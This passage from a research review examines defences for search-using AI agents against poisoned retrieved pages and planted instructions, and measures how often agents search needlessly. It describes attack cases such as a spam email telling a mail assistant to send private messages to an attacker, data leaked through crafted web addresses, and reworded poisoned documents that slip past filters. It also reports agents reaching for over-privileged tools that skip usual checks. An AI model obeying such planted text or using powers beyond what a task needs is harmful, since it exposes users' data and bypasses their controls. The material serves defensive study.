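When the retrieved pages don't settle a question, the model's own knowledge can serve as additional evidence. AstuteRAG, as *RAGSentinel* (2026) describes it, first prompts the model for its existing knowledge, then combines this with the documents, notes where they conflict and answers from whatever seems most reliable. In Shen and colleagues' tests, this worked badly against planted instructions. Llama 3.2 3B's accuracy on the news questions fell from 66% to 3% when the planted document ranked first, probably because the model still had to read the instruction while comparing the sources.

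TRIS, by Bin Munir and colleagues, judges each document separately. It first applies two quick filters. One groups the documents by meaning, using a different model from the one that retrieved them, and keeps the largest group. The other discards documents whose opening words closely repeat the question. An optional memory check then has a language model answer the question without the documents and compare each document with that answer. The check removes a document only if it strongly contradicts the answer and nothing suggests that the facts have changed.

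The two quick filters cut the success rate of the standard PoisonedRAG attack from 67% to 3% on 100 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Bin Munir and colleagues then let the attacker adapt by rewording the poisoned documents. The repetition filter caught almost none of these, and the success rate rose to 32%, compared with 45% for the same attack without any defence. Adding the memory check lowered it to 15% and raised accuracy from 43% to 61%. The check added 16–19 seconds per query, whereas the quick filters and the answer together took about a third of a second.

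This attacker knew that TRIS was in use but did not know its settings. Bin Munir and colleagues have not tested attackers who also know which model does the grouping or what the thresholds are. They also found that TRIS had no advantage over TrustRAG, an earlier defence, when TrustRAG's own memory check was on. With reworded documents, attacks succeeded 27% of the time against TRIS and 20% against TrustRAG, but with only 30 questions this difference could easily be due to chance.

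The memory check can't help when the model knows nothing about the subject. On ten questions about events after the model's training, the check abstained every time, so it removed no good documents but also gave no protection. These are the questions for which an agent most needs to search. The grouping step was reliable with ten or more documents, but with only five, attacks succeeded 85% to 93% of the time.

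## Which defences limit the damage once the model has been deceived?

No filter catches every bad page, so some defences assume that a bad page will sometimes deceive the model, and they restrict what the agent can do next. The strictest can guarantee that text on a web page never triggers a forbidden action. In one test, none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, which plans the agent's actions before the agent reads any untrusted content, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks. These defences do much less to prevent false answers, because an agent can repeat a false claim without taking a forbidden action.

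### Fewer permissions and fewer tools

Least privilege is the old computer security rule that a program should have only the permissions its current task requires. An agent summarising an email needs to read it, but not to send, forward or delete anything. If the agent cannot forward messages, an instruction to forward the email fails even if the model obeys it. The rule also limits the harm from ordinary errors because, as Microsoft points out, a model's mistake can trigger any action the agent can take for its user. A login alone is not enough to enforce this rule. According to OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a valid credential may let an agent into a system without determining which actions it is allowed to take there.

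Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, apply the rule to the list of tools that the model sees at each step. Let $s$ be the set of facts established so far, $R$ the facts that a tool needs in order to run, and $\alpha$ the approvals that it requires. The software shows the model a risky tool only if the task needs it and

$$R \subseteq s \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha \subseteq s.$$

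For example, the tool for sending email might stay hidden until someone has confirmed the recipient. Only trusted steps, such as a question to the user, can add an approval to $s$. On a benchmark that Iyer and Babu built, this defence blocked all injected calls to the targeted risky tools, and the agent could still finish tasks that needed those tools. When they let injected text forge the approvals, the defence failed. It also does not prevent misuse of a tool after approval, such as a false statement in an email that the user wanted to send.

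Hiding powerful tools matters more because some agents use them even when a weaker tool would do. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models in 544 scenarios, each with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones. Any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager and can either use the normal personnel system or write directly to the database, which skips the usual checks. Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones. The rate was 64.9% for Qwen3-8B and below 10% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

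Each ordinary tool returned a temporary error at first, and these errors led the agents to use more powerful tools. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only five scenarios. In 13 scenarios it switched to a powerful tool after trying one ordinary tool, and in 35 it switched after trying two.

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (October 2026) reran the scenarios on eight models in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, labelling each tool with its level of privilege. The labels cut the rate by up to 19.3 percentage points, though on most models they mainly delayed the choice of a powerful tool until the agent had tried every ordinary tool once. Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer low privilege. In the best case, the share of scenarios that the agent completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to 51.1%. Nearly half of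 the scenarios were still either unfinished or finished with more power than necessary, so developers can't rely on the model to avoid powerful tools it doesn't need. Neither study included an attacker, but unneeded power gives an attacker more to misuse.

Skipping an unneeded search is a related form of restraint, which limits what the agent reads rather than what it can do.

### Untrusted pages, private data and a way out

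Some permissions are much more dangerous together than apart. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to send data out.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives the example of an assistant that manages a mailbox. A spam email tells the assistant to collect the user's private messages and send them to the attacker. The theft works because the assistant reads strangers' mail, can see the private messages and can write to anyone. If it read mail only from trusted senders, it would not see the spam email's instruction. If it ran in a test environment without real mail, it would have no private messages to collect. If it could write only to trusted recipients, it could not send the messages to the attacker.

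Meta's rule is that an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session unless a person or some other reliable check supervises it. Meta's third property includes changing anything as well as sending data, so the rule also covers an agent that deletes the user's files. Willison's version does not cover that case because it is a warning about data theft.

A search agent always reads untrusted content, and its requests to web servers can carry data out. If text on a hostile page leads the agent to open a web address that ends with part of a private message, the owner of the server at that address can read that part. An agent that opens live web pages may therefore already have two of the three properties, and connecting it to a mailbox adds the third, access to private data.

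Meta's examples include two agents that use the web. A travel assistant that holds personal data would ask the user to confirm bookings and open only web addresses that trusted sources returned, not ones it had composed itself. A research assistant would browse freely, but in a sandbox without access to the user's logged-in accounts and with little private information. Both designs limit theft and unwanted actions. Meta acknowledges that its rule does not prevent misinformation in the agent's answer.

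### Lockdown Mode

Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, blocks many of the routes through which a hijacked model could leak data. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) announced it for organisations on 13 February, and OpenAI began extending it to personal accounts on 4 June. The setting turns off deep research, agent mode, live connections to other services, file downloads and images in responses. ChatGPT can still browse, but only through copies of pages that OpenAI has stored. No live request leaves OpenAI's network, so if a hijacked model tries to open an address containing a secret, the request doesn't reach the attacker's server.

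The cache is meant to keep data from leaking out, but it does not make the pages safe. A stored copy can include any instruction that was on the page when OpenAI saved it. Common Crawl's saved pages, for example, include thousands with planted instructions. A cached page can therefore still slant an answer or supply a false fact, and it is more likely than a live page to be out of date.

The protection Lockdown Mode gives also depends on how an organisation sets it up. Administrators can keep chosen apps and actions available because some work relies on them, but an app that can send messages may let data leak again. OpenAI designed the setting for people such as executives and security teams, and considers it unnecessary for most users. It removes the most useful feature for someone who mainly uses ChatGPT for long research.

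### Planning before reading

Lockdown Mode applies the same restrictions to every task. CaMeL and FIDES, two research designs from 2025, instead check each action according to what influenced it. Both build on Willison's 2023 proposal to divide the agent between two models. The planner reads the user's request and chooses actions without seeing untrusted text, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text but cannot use tools.

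Suppose a user asks an agent to find the town museum's Sunday opening hours and email them to Alice. In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, the planner writes the whole plan as a short Python program (*Can CaMeLs Talk?*, 2026). The program searches for the museum, stores the returned page, has the quarantined model extract the hours, and emails the result to Alice. The planner fixes these steps and Alice's address before any page arrives. If the page contains an instruction to email someone else, only the quarantined model reads it, and that model cannot send email.

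FIDES comes from Microsoft, where Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, let the planner work one step at a time and track where each piece of data came from. Every piece carries two labels. The first records whether the data is trusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data counts as untrusted. The second lists who may read it. If Alice, Bob and Carol may read one document, and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, then a summary of both may go only to

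$$\{\text{Alice}, \text{Bob}, \text{Carol}\} \cap \{\text{Bob}, \text{Carol}, \text{Dan}\} = \{\text{Bob}, \text{Carol}\}.$$

Before each action, ordinary software compares the labels with a policy. One policy allows a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted text influenced it. Another lets the agent send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner by default. The planner can retrieve the text, but its context then counts as untrusted, and the first policy blocks any later payment. A safer option is to have the quarantined model answer a yes-or-no question about the text, such as whether an email asks for a meeting. The answer is a single bit, too small to hold an instruction, so a policy may let the planner act on it. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was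 available in Agent Framework, the company's software for building agents.

### What the guarantees cover and what they cost

Both designs assume that the user, the planner and the tools are trustworthy. For FIDES, Costa and colleagues prove that private data cannot flow directly to someone who isn't allowed to read it, if the labels and policies are correct. The proof doesn't cover indirect leaks, where an outsider who can see which actions an agent takes could infer something about the private data behind them.

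CaMeL has no comparable proof. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, found two gaps in how it tracks private data. In one, a program can reveal a secret through a step it skips, because CaMeL updates labels only for steps that run. They built an alternative and gave a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound. Attacks still succeeded in two of 1,296 attacked runs of their agent, so sound tracking does not by itself stop every attack.

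Most tests of these designs use AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 everyday tasks in four simulated settings. Costa and colleagues ran it with GPT-4o, an older model. The last four columns show the share of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with policy checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
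| FIDES without policy checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES with policy checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted text prevented most of the attacks, but only the policy checks prevented all of them. A much simpler defence, which starts each task by removing the tools the model considers unnecessary, let 20 attacks through, about as many as FIDES without its checks. With the checks on, FIDES completed an average of 50% of tasks across the four settings, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent. Some of this loss comes from the model's errors in handling hidden data and may shrink as models improve. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks instead of 41%. The rest is harder to recover because some banking tasks require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policy forbids.

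Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces usefulness vary widely. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* describes the loss as comparatively modest and predicts that it will shrink as models get better at planning and writing code. Garby and colleagues found that the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks. In *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents a competing defence, CaMeL completed 29 of 97 tasks, while SecureClaw completed 59 and let through four of 629 attacks. The researchers connected CaMeL to the benchmark through an adapter, which may have caused it to fail some tasks.

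How many tasks an agent can still complete under such a defence depends heavily on whether it needs to read something before it can decide what to do. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) tested an extension of FIDES called Prudentia on copies of GitLab and Reddit, where the agent had only to post a comment or upvote a post. Attacks diverted an ordinary agent from its task in 15% to 61% of cases, depending on the model and site. None diverted Prudentia, which also completed at least as many of the users' tasks as the ordinary agent because the planted text could not distract its planner.

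A search agent usually reads one page to decide what to look for next, so a complete plan written in advance has to anticipate what the pages might contain. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) addresses a similar problem with agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. Its planner writes branches for many possible situations, and about half of those branches never run. The agent kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

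### Why a false fact still gets through

Suppose the museum is open on Sundays, but the agent finds a page that lists it as closed. The quarantined model extracts "closed", and the program emails this to Alice. The plan runs as written, the email goes to the right person, and no private data leaks. Alice still gets the wrong answer, because none of the checks tests whether the museum is closed.

A planted instruction can have the same effect. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that summarises a user's emails and sends the summary to a colleague. If one of the emails contains an instruction to leave the summary empty, the quarantined model may follow it, and the agent then sends an empty summary to the right person. A stricter policy could require the message text to be trusted too, but the agent could then never send anyone what it had found on the web.

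Foerster and colleagues describe a related weakness in plans with branches. The attacker can mislead the model that looks at the screen about which branch applies, but cannot add a step to the plan. In one case, a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement gets the agent to click through to a malicious site, because the plan includes a step for dismissing cookie notices.

The benchmark results have limited relevance to search because Costa and colleagues did not count some attacks that altered text without changing the agent's actions or leaking private data. Those attacks did not break the guarantee, but altered text is the main danger for someone who uses an agent to look things up. FIDES also treats an answer to the user as harmless by default and does not check it against a policy. An agent that only searches public pages and answers questions, with no access to private data, therefore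 gains very little from such a design.

### Asking the user first

Many products ask the user to confirm risky actions. In the code editor Visual Studio Code, for example, GitHub's Copilot Chat can read files without asking but needs approval for other actions. Confirmation works well when requests are rare and easy to judge, such as a payment to an unfamiliar company. If requests are frequent, people may approve them by habit, which Kolluri and colleagues call confirmation fatigue. The studies they cite, from 2011 and 2016, predate such agents, so they do not measure how often people approve an agent's requests without reading them.

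An agent that tracks data can ask for approval less often, because it has to ask only when an action fails a policy check. With o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action needed about 48 approvals for the AgentDojo tasks it completed, while FIDES needed about 19. These runs contained no attacks, so every request was presumably safe to approve. A user who has correctly approved 48 requests in a row has little reason to read the next one carefully.

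Kolluri and colleagues argue that a fair comparison should count this saving. Earlier studies compared protected agents that had to work without approvals with unprotected agents that could act freely, although real products often require unprotected agents to ask for approval. When no agent could ask, the ordinary agent completed 24.3% of tasks, FIDES 50.1% and Prudentia 59.1%. The ordinary agent did so badly only because the rules forbade it every consequential action, which makes the protected designs look better for unsupervised work. For the runs with approvals, the researchers assume that a person would notice and reject any harmful request.

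Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows from it. If an email lists ten tasks, the user can approve the email once rather than answer ten requests. But everything in the email then counts as trusted, including any instruction the user missed. The risk is greater with web pages, where most known planted instructions are invisible to human visitors. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval screens should show where the data came from, but leave their design to future work.

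## When is a search unnecessary, and how often do agents search anyway?

Filters, isolation and policy checks deal with pages an agent has already requested, while skipping a needless search keeps its results from reaching the agent in the first place. In the published tests that counted them, needless searches made up 20% to 41% of all searches, though the models tested were small or are now old. Some newer models skip nearly all needless searches on simple questions, but many agents keep searching even after judging their results useless.

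### Judging a search by its effect

A search is unneeded if the answer would have been as good without it. Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, express this with two scores. Let $s_0(x)$ be the quality of the model's answer to question $x$ without a search, and $s_1(x)$ its quality with one. The benefit of searching is

$$\Delta(x) = s_1(x) - s_0(x),$$

and the search is unneeded when $\Delta(x) \le 0$.

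A search may be unnecessary because the model can answer without it, as with Claude Shannon's birth date, or because the question has no answer, as when a user asks who will be president of the United States in 2075. Earlier results may also be enough. An agent that has read a museum's Sunday opening hours on the museum's own website rarely gains anything by searching for them again.

This definition counts only the quality of the answer, but a search that doesn't change the answer can still give the user a source to check. How much searching is excessive also depends on the stakes, as Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) note in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. In casual conversation a quick answer is usually good enough, while a medical diagnosis can justify many more searches. They therefore set no fixed threshold and instead look for rising cost with little or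 no gain in correctness across a whole set of questions.

An unneeded search is much easier to identify afterwards than beforehand, because $\Delta$ compares two answers and an agent deciding whether to search has neither. Suppose a model is right about a drug's dose 80% of the time and always checks it online. If the pages are accurate, four out of five checks will leave the answer unchanged and therefore count as unneeded. Checking is still the right policy, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong.

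The agent also has to predict both whether it needs help and whether a search will provide it. The first depends only on the model and the question, but the second depends on what the search returns and how well the model uses it. For example, a model may have no information about an obscure village, and a search may find nothing reliable on it either.

Wu, Lee and colleagues measured how far models' decisions about when to search fall short of perfect hindsight. They asked seven models to describe 500 people, products and other subjects from real ChatGPT conversations, and scored each answer by the share of its claims that a judge model could confirm on the web. Each model answered without searching, with a required search, and when free to choose whether to search. The table gives scores for five of the models, with the share of questions searched in brackets.

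| Model | Never searches | Always searches | Model decides | Best choice in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.88 (51%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.88 (51%) |

Gemma searched far more often than was useful, and Mistral never searched. GPT-5.5 searched about as often as the hindsight policy but mostly on the wrong questions, since it scored no better than it did without searching.

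However, the last column is probably too high. If searching made no difference and every answer scored 0.8 or 1.0 with equal chance, the average would be 0.9, but choosing the better of two answers each time would give 0.95. GPT-5.5's word choice was partly random, so part of the gap between 0.86 and 0.94 is probably luck that no agent could have predicted.

### Answerable and unanswerable questions

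In a study that appeared at the EACL conference in March 2026, Xie and colleagues wrote 1,188 questions to test whether models can tell when searching is pointless. Half of the questions have no proper answer. Of these, 146 ask about something unknown, such as the winner of a future World Cup, 192 contain a false premise, such as that tigers lay eggs, and 256 leave out something essential, as when a user asks for the capital of Georgia without saying whether they mean the country or the US state. The answerable half covers similar subjects in questions of similar length, so the models could not rely on superficial differences.

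The correct response to an unanswerable question is to abstain, which can include correcting the premise or asking for clarification, such as which Georgia the user means. Nine models answered every question both without search and with a tool that let them search a 2025 copy of Wikipedia up to ten times per question. GPT-4o-mini graded the responses, and a human annotator agreed with it on 84 of 100 responses to unanswerable questions.

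With the search tool, average accuracy on answerable questions rose 13.3 percentage points, from 55.5% to 68.8%, while correct abstention on unanswerable questions fell 7.0 points, from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's headline figures of 24.0% and 12.8% are the same changes relative to the starting values.

In one example, a user asked for the coordinates of the lost city of Atlantis. Without search, the model Kimi-K2 explained that nobody has shown that Atlantis existed. After one search, it gave the coordinates of a rock formation in Mauritania.

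The average fall in abstention comes largely from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by only about 2.5 points on average, from 52.7% to 50.2%, and Kimi-K2 improved slightly. The gain on answerable questions was much more consistent, with all nine models improving by at least 10 points. On the published averages, the search tool increases the total number of correct responses unless more than about two-thirds of the questions are unanswerable. Few users ask that many unanswerable questions, so these results support searching more selectively rather than giving up search.

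One likely reason for the fall is that people write about what they know and seldom explain that a question has no answer. Only 13–22% of the documents that models retrieved for unanswerable questions contained any sign that the question was unanswerable. The models abstained at least 89% of the time when all of the retrieved evidence pointed towards abstaining, but less than 20% of the time when none of it did. This correlation may not be causal, because the questions with the clearest warnings may also be the easiest to recognise as unanswerable.

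Xie and colleagues also gave OpenAI's o4-mini its own search tool and raised the maximum number of searches from 0 to 19. Accuracy on answerable questions peaked at a limit of around seven. Correct abstention kept falling, from 52.3% with no searches to 46.3% with a limit of 19. Besides wasting money, the extra searches made the model more likely to answer questions it should have declined.

### Tokens Per Correctness

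To compare cost with accuracy, Xie and colleagues introduce Tokens Per Correctness (TPC), the average cost of each correct response. For a question $q$, let $g_q$ be the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ the number it reads and $n_q$ the number of searches. Then

$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,n_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}.$$

Each token read counts as a quarter of a token written, and each search adds a fixed 500 tokens. A response is correct if it gives the right answer to an answerable question or abstains on an unanswerable one.

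For example, suppose a model answers four questions from memory, reading 100 tokens and writing 200 each time. Each question comes to $200 + 25 = 225$ tokens, for a total of 900. If two responses are correct, TPC is 450. If the model instead searches once per question and reads 1,300 tokens each time, each question comes to $200 + 325 + 500 = 1{,}025$ tokens, for a total of 4,100. If three responses are correct, TPC is about 1,367.

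Xie and colleagues treat a rising TPC as a sign of over-searching. In this example, though, TPC triples even though one of the searches corrected a wrong answer. In their main test, average TPC doubled from 382 to 765 when the models could search, although total accuracy improved. TPC is therefore a measure of price, and it shows over-searching clearly only when correctness has stopped rising. The o4-mini test reached that point after about three searches:

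| Searches allowed | Average of answer and abstention accuracy | TPC |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 |
| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 |

Agents also used more resources when search results were poor. When Xie and colleagues replaced Wikipedia with a noisy collection of general web pages that excluded all Wikipedia content, average TPC across six models rose from about 733 to 2,607. Answer accuracy fell only from 71.4% to 70.1% and abstention stayed at about 50%, so nearly all of the increase came from extra resource use, which they attribute to additional searches. If so, agents read more pages when the pages are worse, which matters for security as well as resource use.

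More reasoning had a similar effect. Raising o4-mini's reasoning setting from low to high nearly tripled its TPC, from 517 to 1,492, while overall accuracy fell from 60.4% to 60.0%. A deep research system built on the same model had a TPC of about 38,900.

Over-searching can also build up during a conversation. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini conversations of one to nine turns that all ended with the same question. When the earlier questions were all answerable, the model became less likely to abstain on the last one. When they were all unanswerable, its abstention rate held steady or improved slightly. The model seems to continue the pattern of the earlier turns. TPC rose in every case, though some of the increase is unavoidable because each turn adds text for the model to read.

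TPC does not count unneeded searches directly, so Xie and colleagues estimated them separately. They took the questions that six models had got right, cut off each run after successively fewer searches, and made the model answer with what it had. The models had averaged 0.62 searches per question, but 0.36 would have been enough. They therefore searched 70.5% more than necessary, which means about 41% of their searches were unneeded. The estimate leaves out the questions that the models got wrong, where the share of unneeded searches may have been greater. It also counts searches as unneeded when the model merely guessed correctly without them.

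### Testing each step of a search

In *Search Wisely*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined individual steps instead of whole answers. They studied R1-Searcher and Search-R1, two versions of Qwen2.5-7B that other researchers had trained to search, on four sets of questions that require several facts to answer.

The researchers first have a language model divide each run into steps. For each step with a search, they keep everything the agent had written up to that point, remove the search, and add a sentence committing the agent to answer from its own knowledge. If this answer matches the one it gave after searching, the step counts as over-searching. Suppose an agent needs the birthplace of a film's director and has already found the director's name. If it gives the same birthplace with and without a second search, that search was unneeded, though the earlier search for the name may have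 been essential.

By this measure, R1-Searcher could have skipped 20.2% of its search steps and Search-R1 27.7%. The measure checks only whether the two answers agree, so a search that left a wrong answer unchanged also counts as unneeded.

To measure under-searching, Wu, Zhang and colleagues take each step where the agent did not search and give the same small question to a stronger model, GPT-4o. They count a failure when the two answers differ. The failure rate was 63% for R1-Searcher and 34% for Search-R1. These figures probably overstate under-searching, because some errors will be reasoning mistakes that no search would have fixed, and GPT-4o is sometimes wrong.

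Even so, the same agents searched when they didn't need to and failed to search when they should have. A general instruction to search less would address only the first error and might worsen the second.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues also compared the number of searches with the number of facts each question requires. On the MuSiQue question set, Search-R1 ran more searches than the number of facts required on 51.2% of questions, and it got most of those questions wrong. This is weaker evidence of waste, since an agent may need a second search when its first fails.

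### Why agents search when they don't need to

One proposed cause of unneeded searches is how developers train search agents. Search-R1 received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else, so a correct answer after six searches earned the same reward as a correct answer from memory. If each search reduced the reward by $c$, another search would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than $c$. With $c = 0$, any improvement justifies another search, and the reward does not discourage searches that bring no improvement.

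The clearest test of this explanation comes from *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, in which Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) trained models to solve maths problems with tools. When they rewarded only correct answers, the number of rounds of tool use grew by 65% during training. When they also rewarded efficiency, tool use fell by 61–67%, depending on the model's size, and accuracy did not fall. A maths tool is more predictable than a web search, so the size of the effect may not carry over to search.

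Another proposed cause is that models estimate their own knowledge poorly. To measure a model's knowledge, Zeng and colleagues had it answer each problem 1,024 times without tools. Its success rate was barely related to how often it used tools when tools were available. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls on problems that it solved unaided more than 90% of the time, yet it often used no tool on problems that it almost never solved unaided.

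Wu, Zhang and colleagues support the same explanation with evidence from search. They had models answer each question five times and compared the runs by confidence, measured as the probability the model assigned to the words of its own search queries. The more confident runs were more accurate in 10 of 16 comparisons and equally accurate in the other six. But a model can be confident about how to word a query without knowing whether it needs to search.

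A model's internal state may contain better information about whether it needs a tool than its behaviour suggests. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded the internal activity of six models just before they responded to a task. They trained a simple classifier to predict from this activity whether the model would fail without a tool. Given one task where the model needed a tool and one where it did not, the classifier ranked them correctly 89–96% of the time. It did nearly as well among tasks of similar difficulty, so it was not just separating easy tasks from hard ones. Yet the models often called tools on easy tasks.

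Wu, Lee and colleagues found similarly that, with web search, a classifier using a model's internal state usually predicted whether the model needed help better than the model's own statements did. But their classifiers could not reliably predict whether a search would help, presumably because that depends on pages the model has not seen.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, show that agents also fail to act on judgements they can express. In some of their tests, the search tool returned only paragraphs about unrelated questions. The researchers used a separate copy of the conversation to ask the agent whether each result was useful. The seven agents called 97–100% of these results useless, but most kept searching. After five useless results in a row, five of the seven answered at most 7% of questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 reached this point on 284 questions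 and answered only one by itself. When the researchers forced it to answer at that point, it got 114 right. The more recent Claude Sonnet 5 did better, and its decisions to stop partly followed its judgements.

The standard instructions in these tests did not mention that models had only eight actions or that an unanswered question counted as wrong, which makes the models' persistence more understandable. But even when the researchers added both facts, the three smallest models mostly waited until their last permitted action to answer. Dong and colleagues found a similar gap between knowledge and action in models that recognised a page as unreliable but still relied on it.

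### Measurements on newer models

Some products already search mainly when they need to. Pathirage and Srijomkwan (2026) wrote 400 multiple-choice questions for *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?*, 200 about widely known facts and 200 about news from November 2025, after the models' training. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast each searched on only two of the questions about known facts and on 90–92% of the news questions. Mistral Small never searched on the questions about known facts, but it also searched on only 20% of the news questions, often choosing the option for insufficient information instead.

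Wording accounts for part of this success. More than half of the news questions contained a year or a word such as "recent", but only one of the well-known questions did. Without such a cue, GPT-5 mini's search rate on the news questions fell from 98% to 82%, and Grok's from 99% to 77%. The well-known questions were also very easy, since every model answered at least 98.5% of them correctly without searching. The test therefore provides little evidence about questions near the limit of a model's knowledge, where deciding whether to search is hardest.

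Models search far more often on other tasks. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested three models on supplying the bibliographic details of scientific papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched for 99.9% of the papers, Gemini 3 Flash for 97.6% and GPT-5 for 94.7%. GPT-5 skipped the search for only 12.2% of the popular papers, whose details it was most likely to know. Searching may be worthwhile even for famous papers, because a citation has to be exact and GPT-5's accuracy was only 85.1% when it relied on memory.

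Amani and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched far more often than GPT-5.3-chat on the same prompts, but their comparison has the same limitation. We can't tell which model was closer to the right number of searches without knowing how good each answer would have been with and without a search.

On harder research tasks, making many searches does not guarantee success. In *Teaching AI Through Benchmark Construction* (2026), GPT-5.5 had the highest score, 67.1 out of 100, with an average of 41 tool calls per question. GLM 5.1 averaged 62 calls and scored 42.3, while Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 18 and scored 43.1.

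*K-BrowseComp* (2026), which tests agents on research questions about Korea, allowed up to ten searches per question. Most models searched more on questions they got wrong than on those they got right, and the gap was especially large for GPT-5.5. This doesn't show that the extra searches were unneeded or caused the errors, because hard questions lead to both more searching and more mistakes. Some failed attempts might also have succeeded with a higher limit.

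## Does searching less make an agent safer?

Skipping a search that could not have improved the answer almost certainly makes an agent a little safer, because the agent never reads the pages that search would have returned. But skipping useful searches can make the agent less safe, because further searches may help it notice that a page it has already read is misleading. In one set of tests, requiring a model to search nine times instead of three lowered the attack success rate from 50% to 37%. The benefit of searching less therefore depends on which searches the agent skips, and no published study appears to have measured that benefit directly.

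### The argument for skipping unneeded searches

Any search can bring a bad document into the context, so an agent that skips unneeded searches lowers its exposure without making its answers worse. Iyer and Babu make a similar case for hiding risky tools that a task doesn't require.

Expected harm is the product of exposure, susceptibility and the harm if deceived. If a task needs no search and the agent makes none, its exposure through search is zero, so the expected harm through search is zero too. This holds for weak and strong models, and even for attacks nobody has thought of yet, whereas filters and special training can't guarantee such protection.

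The argument is weaker when the agent skips only some of the searches in a task. Its exposure still falls, but its susceptibility may rise, because the skipped pages might have contradicted a bad page that it did read. This also makes it harder to say which searches are unneeded. A second search can look unneeded when it only confirms the first, but it could have been the agent's only protection had the first page been wrong.

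### How exposure grows with the number of pages

If each of $n$ documents is bad with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are good is $(1-p)^n$, and the exposure is

$$E(n) = 1-(1-p)^n.$$

Dong and colleagues traced 4.3% of ordinary search results to content farms and similar sites. If $p$ is 4.3%, one search with five results has a $1 - 0.957^5 = 19.7\%$ chance of returning at least one such result. For three searches with five results each, the chance is 48.3%.

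Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks and makes one search per task, with each search returning five results. About 197 tasks are exposed to at least one low-quality page. If the agent skips the search in 277 tasks, in line with the 27.7% of search steps that the agent Search-R1 could have skipped, the number of exposed tasks falls to about 143.

This calculation illustrates exposure to low-quality pages and does not forecast attacks. The 4.3% is uncertain because a language model, GPT-4.1, classified the sites. Planted instructions are much rarer. Khodayari and colleagues found them on about 8 in a million pages on the public web. At that rate, a task with five results has a 0.004% chance of exposure, or one in 25,000. Skipping 27.7% of the searches would still remove 27.7% of these exposures, but that would be very few unless agents read such pages far more often than chance would suggest.

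When $p$ is small, $E(n)$ is close to $np$, so tripling the number of pages nearly triples the exposure. At 4.3%, exposure grows more slowly because many tasks are already exposed after the first search.

### Bad pages come in clusters

The formula assumes that one bad result doesn't change the chance that the next will be bad. This is almost certainly false, just as repeated attacks on one agent tend to succeed or fail together. *Bounded Provisional Visibility* (2026) reports a test of poisoned documents written for particular queries. The documents appeared in the results for 75–100% of those queries, 12–38% of other queries on the same topic, and none of 40 unrelated queries.

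Clustering can change the result a great deal. Imagine that 43% of the pages are bad in a tenth of all subjects, and that there are no bad pages in the rest. The average is still 4.3%, but the exposure from five results, averaged over all subjects, is now

$$0.1 \times (1-0.57^5) = 9.4\%,$$

about half the earlier figure. With fifteen results it is 10.0%. Extra searches on the same subject therefore add almost no exposure, since an agent working on a bad subject has probably met a bad page already and an agent working on a clean one never will.

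The effect on safety also depends on which searches the agent skips. In this example, about 94 of 1,000 tasks are exposed. If the 277 skipped searches are spread evenly over all subjects, the number falls to 68, but if they all concern clean subjects, it stays at 94.

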